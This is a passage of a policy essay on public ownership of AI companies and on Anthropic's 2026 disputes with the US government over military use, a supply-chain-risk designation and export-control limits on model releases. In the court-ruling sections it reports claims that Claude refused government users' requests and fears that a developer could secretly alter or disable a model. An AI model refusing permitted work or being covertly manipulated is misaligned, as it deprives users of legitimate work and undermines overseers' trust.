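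On 5 June, between Sanders's article and his bill, Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner" with AI companies. He gave no percentage and did not mention voting rights. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that supporters in the industry had talked about stakes of 1–5%. Part of Trump's stated reason was that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its profits.

On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same proportion of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as "very preliminary" and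 says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

Reports in early June named Anthropic among the companies talking to officials about shares or profit-sharing. But on 2 July, Freifeld and Alper of Reuters reported that, according to a source, Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* points out that this denial came from an unnamed person. Anthropic declined to comment. The two accounts could both be right if the earlier talks were about profit-sharing rather than shares. Anthropic supports the general idea, since it has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

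The amount the public would get depends mostly on the size of the stake. The table applies Sanders's 5% annual payout to three possible funds, assuming a population of 342 million.

| Fund's holding | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6bn | $2.1bn | about $6 |
| 5% of every company Sanders would tax | $700bn | $35bn | about $100 |
| 50% of every company Sanders would tax | $7,000bn | $350bn | about $1,000 |

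Even these payments may be hard to make, because many AI companies spend their income on growth and pay no dividends. Semafor quotes one sceptic who expects this to continue for "a very long time". The fund could sell shares instead, but selling 5% of its holding every year would shrink a 50% stake to about 30% within ten years, and the government would gradually lose the control that Sanders also wants.

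Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Semafor thought a government stake would probably never happen, but warned that companies find it hard to say no to Trump. In late August, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still discussed the fund as something that might happen.

### Income, votes, board seats and state operation

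A "public stake" could mean anything from a yearly payment to full control of a developer. The least intrusive version would give the government income without votes, for example through non-voting shares. A developer could then refuse an official's request as easily as before, but the government might lose money by refusing the developer. If officials delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which is trivial for the federal budget. Under Sanders's bill, a 10% fall across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion, about a tenth of annual federal spending, and payments to voters would shrink.

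As with Intel, a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over rivals such as Google. Altman's plan for equal stakes would remove this problem among the companies that joined. Officials would still have a reason to favour those companies over a start-up outside the fund, or over an open-weight model that people could use for free instead of paying the fund's companies.

Voting shares would give the government more power, though less than Sanders suggests. Shareholders vote on directors and mergers, but they don't normally vote on whether to release a model. With half the votes, the commission could block a merger or the other shareholders' choice of directors, but it would need their support to get its own choices approved.

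The commission's ability to refuse the president is less certain. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. If a president could dismiss the AI commissioners too, the limit of four members from one party would offer little protection.

With control of the board, the government could stop a release or replace the chief executive, and the company's managers could no longer refuse its demands. Sanders promised the public equal representation on each company's board, but the summary of his bill mentions only voting shares. The same commission would also be the largest owner of every big American developer. In Friedman's terms, a dissident whom one company turned away would find that the next company had the same owner. A common owner may also weaken competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that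 American air fares were 3–7% higher because the airlines shared so many large investors, though other economists dispute the result.

If the government ran AI developers itself, the researchers would work for it, and there would be no company to refuse its demands. Staff could resign, but if the government ran the only project, they could not do the same work elsewhere. The American nuclear weapons laboratories are a partial exception, because the government owns them but contractors run them. A contractor can decline to renew its contract, but the government keeps the laboratory and the weapons designs.

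The state could operate an AI developer without having a monopoly. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and Schneier (2026) propose a "public option", in which public institutions build models that compete with private ones. Users could then refuse either the state's models or the companies'. Their example is Apertus, a language model from Swiss universities. Sanders and Schneier accept that Apertus can't seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance, so for now a public option would mainly help people who can manage with a weaker model.

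### What Norway and Alaska do differently

Sanders and Altman both cite existing wealth funds as models. Norway's fund, which invests the state's oil income, is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman. Parliament and the finance ministry set its rules, but a branch of the central bank chooses the shares. The fund may invest only outside Norway and may hold at most 10% of the votes in a listed company. Ministers therefore can't use it to direct Norwegian employers. A separate, much smaller state fund buys Norwegian shares and may own at most 15% of any company.

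The main fund does use its votes, and it publishes them five days before each shareholders' meeting. In 2025 it opposed a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but most other shareholders supported the package and it passed.

Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning, arguing that the fund's oil shares have not made oil companies greener and that the government's dependence on those companies has held back climate policy. But the fund owns only small stakes in foreign oil companies. Norway's dependence comes mainly from oil taxes and from a ministry's direct 67% stake in Equinor, the national oil company. Senator Sanders's bill resembles the Equinor stake more than the fund.

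Norway had kept its ministers out of its sovereign wealth fund's individual investments for years, but in November 2025 politicians changed the fund's ethics procedure when it threatened the most valuable ones. An ethics council advises the fund to drop companies that contribute to serious abuses. The fund had recently sold its shares in several Israeli banks and in Caterpillar, an American maker of bulldozers, and the US State Department objected. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, then warned that the same rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which made up a large part of its portfolio. Parliament suspended new exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules.

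Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature can spend only the fund's earnings, and since 1982 it has used part of them to pay residents a dividend. The fund has over $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

Politicians have more direct influence over Alaska's fund than over Norway's. Alaska's governor appoints all six trustees, two of them from the state cabinet. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state supreme court upheld the veto, although a formula in state law would have produced a larger payment. Candidates have campaigned on the size of the dividend ever since. In 2021 the trustees dismissed the fund's director, Angela Rodell, who had warned against larger withdrawals. She called her dismissal political retribution,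 which the trustees denied.

The dividend also made voters protective of the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskan voters opposed letting the government spend some of its earnings. An AI dividend could make voters protective of the AI companies themselves. Alaska's fund invests in a wide range of companies, so Alaskans can vote to regulate or tax oil producers more heavily without much effect on its value. Owners of an AI fund would lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the companies' profits. If Trump is right that payments would make people like AI better, they would probably also make people less willing to restrain it.

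The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* also objects that Sanders's fund would own the AI companies directly, unlike most stable wealth funds. A plan closer to Norway's would tax AI companies and invest the money elsewhere, giving the public income without making the government a part-owner of companies it regulates. Its main drawback is that a profits tax raises little from companies still losing money, while a tax paid in shares would raise a great deal at once.

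### Would public ownership restrain AI companies or strengthen them?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned on 5 June that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Hours later, Trump spoke in favour of public stakes (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). Sacks compared a government AI to a central bank digital currency, a form of state money that many conservatives fear because officials might use it to monitor or block payments. He thought a government AI would be more dangerous because it could also influence what people know and decide.

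Small stakes could carry some of this danger too. NetChoice, a technology industry group, fears that officials would use the government's shares to quietly press developers about what their models may tell people. American law might protect users better if the government took full control. In a 1995 case about the railway company Amtrak, the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government under the First Amendment if the government created it by special law for public purposes and keeps the power to appoint most of its directors. Courts might extend that rule to a nationalised AI developer, which would then have to respect free speech as other public bodies do. A 5% stake would fall far short of this test, but it could still make a chief executive more responsive to informal requests from the White House.

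Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to every form of state ownership. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and shares or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He mainly argues that nobody can know in advance which technical methods or products will work best, and that companies find out by competing. Officials who co-owned the leading developers would have to choose which of them deserved support, and would tend to protect the methods they had already paid for. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general rules, much as Hayek did.

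Thierer's argument is strongest against control of several companies at once, as in Sanders's bill. It is weaker against a small non-voting stake, which would let the companies choose their own methods. It also barely addresses risks to outsiders, because competition can show which model customers prefer but not whether that model is safe for everyone else.

Other critics expect government ownership to make the companies stronger. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier think AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give away in shares. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. The Decoder suggests that a government shareholding would also make a bailout of OpenAI more likely. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to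 bail out AI companies, but a later Congress could pay for a bailout with other money.

CEI's *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create “Misalignment by Design”*, from another free-market group, accuses OpenAI of proposing policies that would align technology with political power. A company that gave the government shares to gain its protection might later be unable to refuse the government's requests.

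Socialists reply that private owners already rule, and that nobody elected them. A few executives decide how powerful their models should become and when to release them, and these decisions affect people who have never bought the product. Hayek answered complaints about private power by saying that a person can usually deal with someone else, but a worker whose employer replaces him with AI can't avoid the consequences by choosing a different chatbot. This extends Dahl's argument about companies and their employees to everyone a company's technology affects. Sanders argues that keeping the government out would leave a handful of billionaires in charge.

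Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further than Sanders and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Few people would let a private company keep a nuclear weapon because it made promises. Ackerman also points out that some people who build AI publicly say it has a substantial chance of killing everyone, and that outsiders can't tell whether they mean it or are trying to impress investors.

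Sanders and Ackerman make a good case that private control is unaccountable, but a weaker case that ownership is the remedy. In June 2026 the government used export controls to shut off Anthropic's most advanced models without owning any of the company. Inspections and disclosure rules could give outsiders the information Ackerman says they lack, while a state-run developer could easily classify that information. Ownership goes beyond regulation by letting the public share in the profits and influence choices that regulators did not foresee. Socialists could fairly answer that companies rich enough to shape elections will eventually weaken any regulation. If so, reducing the companies' wealth might be necessary, but a tax could do that without making the president's nominees part-owners of every leading developer.

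### A single national project

The most centralised form of state control would be a single national project that took over the work of all the leading developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to step in once they saw advanced AI as decisive for military power. He thought developers and cloud providers would probably join the government in a venture resembling the Pentagon's work with its main contractors, with a few hundred of the best researchers moving to a secure site. He did not expect officials to confiscate the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that disputes over who sets the limits on military AI also make nationalisation more plausible.

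In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of thinking. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. Despite the Manhattan Project comparison, it did not ask Congress to merge or buy the companies.

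Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. He ordered the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories in one research platform. This centralises a good deal of government science, but the order did not transfer the frontier developers' shares, staff or model weights to the government. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They remain rivals, so the department can switch suppliers, and a developer that left the mission would still have its other customers.

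Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought weighed the arguments for merging all these efforts in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it very unclear whether merging would be good overall, but leaned against it because it would concentrate power.

Aschenbrenner argued that only a government can protect AI companies' models from a determined foreign intelligence service. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project might be better protected and would leave fewer places to attack. But it would also be a more valuable target, and foreign spies could concentrate on it. The original Manhattan Project had extraordinary security for its time, yet Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union enough information to copy the American plutonium bomb.

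A merger would also affect how fast developers race. Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of China. It can pause for two months of safety work before the rival catches up, while a merged project could pause for nine. But China might treat the merger as a military threat and speed up, for example by merging its own developers. If that cut the American lead over China to one month, the merged project would have less time for safety work than the leading company had alone. Nobody knows how strongly China would react, but public talk of a race for AGI, such as the commission's, would probably make the reaction stronger.

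Supporters of a national project also say it would be more accountable. A president has to win elections, and Congress can investigate a programme or cut its budget. Aschenbrenner thought these old institutions would restrain the use of superhuman AI better than a chief executive's good intentions. But they need information to do so, and a secret AI project could escape most scrutiny even if it were legally accountable. During the Manhattan Project, most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman was fully briefed only after he became president.

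The danger of abuse is the best argument against a single project. The main value of having several developers is that other people can use AI of comparable quality to respond to government misuse. If an official used AI to spy on opponents, for example, they could use it to find evidence of the spying or defend the targeted computers. Having several developers would not prevent the misuse itself, because the official needs only one willing supplier. In a single project, a few leaders could keep the most capable models for themselves, which would also make it easier for them to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson therefore consider it more useful to build safeguards into whichever arrangement emerges than to push for a merger. If a national project did go ahead, letting courts, Congress and independent researchers use its best models would preserve some of the protection that rival developers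 now provide.

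## Anthropic's disputes with the US government over military use and model release

The US government owns no part of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, but it used its powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude without two limits, and the government tried to bar the company from federal work and from doing business with military contractors. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for nineteen days.

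### The contract and its two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer.

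The department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract, and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

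In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

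Anthropic had different reasons for opposing autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, though a better model might be. It objected to surveillance because existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, a problem that grows worse as models improve. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy location records from data brokers, but until recently it could not have employed enough analysts to turn them into a file on every citizen.

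The department answered that these decisions were not a supplier's to make. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Congress can change surveillance law if it is out of date, and voters did not choose Anthropic to fill the gap. The weakness in this answer is that the government's own lawyers initially decide what is "lawful". The National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it.

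### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The contract allows all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the clauses it published mostly referred back to existing laws and department policies. The clause on weapons, for example, applied only where the law or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans.

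OpenAI also kept some practical control, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involves some of its staff. Amodei told his employees that this safety layer was "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, but he was right that a promise to obey current law adds little to the law. xAI had reportedly accepted the department's terms a few days earlier, and Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April.

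These agreements gave the armed forces other suppliers, so Anthropic could not force its terms on them for long. For the same reason, its refusal protected the public less than it might seem.

### The deadline and the penalties

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

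The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it against Anthropic, and nobody has tested in court whether an official can use it to rewrite a software licence. The government's regulations let a company reject an order if the customer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were such terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The department could have replied that an emergency law would be of little use if suppliers could avoid it through their own terms of sale.

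Judge Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are less contradictory than they sound, since a country that buys most of its gas from a neighbour it distrusts may want both to secure the supply and to replace it. But to defend both threats on these grounds, the department would have had to show that it distrusted Anthropic for reasons other than their dispute over terms.

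On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth responded a little over an hour later. Anthropic received two letters from the department on 4 March. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the letters relied on separate laws, one covering the whole federal procurement system and the other only military supply chains.

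| Measure | What it barred |
|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Anthropic's products in the department's national security systems |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Anthropic's products in the department's supply chain, including through subcontractors |

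Hegseth's post went furthest, saying that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google are military contractors, and they also rent Anthropic the computers that run Claude. If they had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic could have lost the ability to serve any customers. The formal designations that followed were much narrower.

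Among civilian agencies, the personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and within a week the Treasury, the State Department and the health department had begun removing Anthropic's products or ending their contracts. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to do the same. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still trying to reach an agreement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

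### Why two courts disagreed

Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and allows no other court to hear them. Anthropic therefore had to litigate in two courts, and it brought its other claims before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

She suspended the two directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the department's AI supplies during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News'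 *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. For the next few months Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but could not win new defence contracts, as Axios reported in May. Both courts then issued full rulings and again reached opposite results.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation at issue | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
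| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What caused the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice and a chance to reply | Unlawfully denied | Adequate |
| Result | Designation and both directives unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Judge Lin held that an American company arguing openly over a contract did not fit this description. Section 4713 is easier to apply to a domestic supplier because it covers any person who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate how it works.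 Both courts could therefore be right about the law they were applying.

They also looked at the evidence differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The judges thought this left the department reasonably unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

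Both incidents look less serious in Judge Lin's account. In the best-known refusal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking with a contractor had questioned Claude's use, but Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection. She also found that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model after delivering it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

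Judge Lin's findings largely resolve the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. They don't fully resolve the majority's worry about training, because a developer's choices are already built into the model when the department receives it. The department tests each new model, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The same worry applies to models from OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. The other companies had signed the clause, which a supporter of the ruling could cite as the difference, but signing would not remove the danger the government described to Judge Lin, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said.

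The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether it had done so here. In passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and still won a large contract in 2025. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," the majority concluded, despite Hegseth's remarks about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Judge Lin noted that the two limits had also been in force for two years without objection from the department. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after newspapers had reported the dispute.

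The timing can't show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's refusal or its criticism, since Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. A company that refused quietly, or one that complained but signed, would be a better test, but neither exists. The department's four-page justification is more revealing because it lists among its reasons that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That is hard to reconcile with a purely contractual motive, and it appeared in an official memo, whereas the majority could discount Hegseth's post as bluster. The courts also placed the burden of proof on different parties. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Judge Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause.

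### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. Law professor Eugene Volokh writes in Reason that she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, and so did not reach the free speech question. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk, but the summary almost certainly omits the word "not", since that view would have supported the majority. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

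Malice matters because "manipulate" comes at the end of a statutory list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, and on that reading "manipulate" means something underhand. On a broader reading, any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests, as all the leading developers do, might be manipulating it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The majority can answer that Congress chose "any person" and could have written "adversary", as it had in the earlier law.

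On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice Congress required. The law allows him to delay notice in an emergency, but the department's claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the 180 days it allowed for removing Claude.

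The petition was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

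### A veto over the military, or a right to decline a sale

The best argument for the government is that whoever controls force in a democracy should answer to voters and their representatives. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the forces rely on. Mistral's chief executive made much the same argument at the French parliamentary inquiry.

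A supplier's limits pose the greatest practical danger once the armed forces have built their work around a single model. Michael said that Anthropic offered in a December 2025 meeting to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. An elected government has good reason not to depend on a supplier for such permission, whatever the supplier's motives.

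The government could end that dependence by buying from someone else, and nobody disputed its right to do so. Judge Lin said the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. At the May hearing, according to Axios, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply stop doing business with the company, a less intrusive step that the law required it to consider first. The government's lawyer replied that the government had needed to act quickly.

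A company's right to decline a sale means little if the government can respond by cutting off its other customers. In 2011 the Danish drug company Lundbeck stopped its distributors from selling a sedative to American prisons that used it in executions. Prison officials thought a foreign company was obstructing a lawful punishment that voters supported, and they had a point. They looked for other drugs, suppliers and methods, but they did not order every hospital that treated prisoners to stop buying medicine from Lundbeck. Hegseth's post in effect imposed that kind of ban on Anthropic.

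The section 4713 designation goes further than declining to buy from Anthropic but stops short of a boycott. A department that distrusts a model has a reason to keep it out of its contractors' military work as well as its own computers, because the same faults could enter through either. But the exclusion has no end date, and being labelled a security threat frightens customers outside defence. The technology trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might make them a supply chain risk. If the ruling stands, the next company asked to accept a clause it dislikes will know that if it refuses, it could lose access to the department's whole supply chain as well as the contract.

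### The June export-control order

The government wanted Anthropic's help again within weeks of calling it a security risk. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered defenders its new Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Senior White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on Mythos ten days later, and press reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

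On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Both became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the episode as part of a new system for controlling releases.

Export controls can apply to AI models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it did when it stopped Nvidia from selling certain chips to China in 2022. If a requirement covers a model, a company that can't check every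 user's nationality may have to switch the model off for everyone, including Americans.

The theory is easiest to defend when a developer sends a model's weights overseas. It is harder to defend when the weights stay on American computers and a foreign customer receives only answers, because the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use of a computer as an export of the software on it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover it. The government can respond that a detailed answer may contain controlled technology, such as a working method of attack, and that a foreign spy who can use the model from abroad doesn't need the weights.

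There are serious security reasons for some government control of AI models. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, who may be able to open an account with a false name. Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of Anthropic's models. But withdrawing a model takes it from defenders too, and they may lose more than attackers if a comparable model is available elsewhere. The government would need to compare the effects on attackers and defenders, and the public can't tell how carefully it has done so.

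A company also has fewer ways to challenge an export order than a procurement decision. Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation partly because it was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground for overturning a federal agency's badly reasoned decision. The export control law exempts the Commerce Department from such challenges. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but courts tend to defer to the government when it says a foreign threat is involved.

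### Voluntary review or licensing?

An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis argues that developers now face a licensing system in practice, because they have seen what the Commerce Department can do if a company ignores a request.

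Advance testing is sensible in itself. Regulators approve new aircraft and medicines before anyone may sell them, and few people consider this an abuse of power. But an aircraft maker can read the standards before it designs a wing, and can appeal if the regulator departs from them. The AI framework offers much less certainty. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

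Control over timing gives officials a lot of leverage even if they never block a model. Suppose a developer earns an extra $20 million a day while its newest model is the best available, and expects rivals to catch up in 100 days. A five-day review costs it $100 million, and a 30-day review costs it $600 million. An official who can choose between the two controls $500 million of the company's income, which is two and a half times the maximum value of Anthropic's military agreement.

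Hayek's distinction between general rules and case-by-case orders helps separate safety regulation from this kind of pressure. A rule that required testing of every model above a published level of hacking ability would apply equally to a government's friends and critics. The June order named only Anthropic and, as far as the public knows, applied no published threshold. OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that officials were worried about capable models in general rather than singling out Anthropic. But the government gave Anthropic an order and made only a request to OpenAI, and it has not explained why.

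The way a restriction ends can also show why officials imposed it. They are probably regulating safety if they lift it after a developer fixes a specific weakness and would do the same for any rival. But if they lift it after the developer softens its position on military use, they are using their power over releases to win a separate dispute. The government could make this easier to judge by publishing its reasons within a few months, with the dangerous details removed, and letting a judge with a security clearance read the rest. It could also assign release reviews to officials who have no part in buying AI for the armed forces.

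### What made refusal possible, and what it cost

The contract brought in at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the government's penalties, if they stood in full, could remove 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the contract's maximum yearly value. Anthropic made this estimate while suing the government, and because the injunction came early, nobody found out whether it was right.

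Some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask whether it was safe to keep dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These customers were reacting to a label and two social media posts, and no court had yet decided whether the government could enforce them.

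Anthropic withstood this largely because it had ample money and other customers. Its $30 billion funding round in February was 150 times the most it could have earned from the military agreement. A start-up that got most of its income from defence contractors might have gone bankrupt in the 27 days between Hegseth's post and the first injunction, or more likely would have signed. The courts blocked the widest measures, but slowly, and the D.C. Circuit left the narrower exclusion in place throughout.

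Former judges, retired military leaders and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Only one outside brief supported the government. Anthropic lost, but this support probably made the dispute harder to settle quietly on the department's terms.

The government's interest in Claude also helped Anthropic. Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and other officials wanted Mythos. A developer with an ordinary model would have had much less to bargain with. But the government may also want to compel access to a model it badly wants, or restrict it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act made sense only because Claude was capable, and the Commerce Department had a reason to control Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they were more capable.

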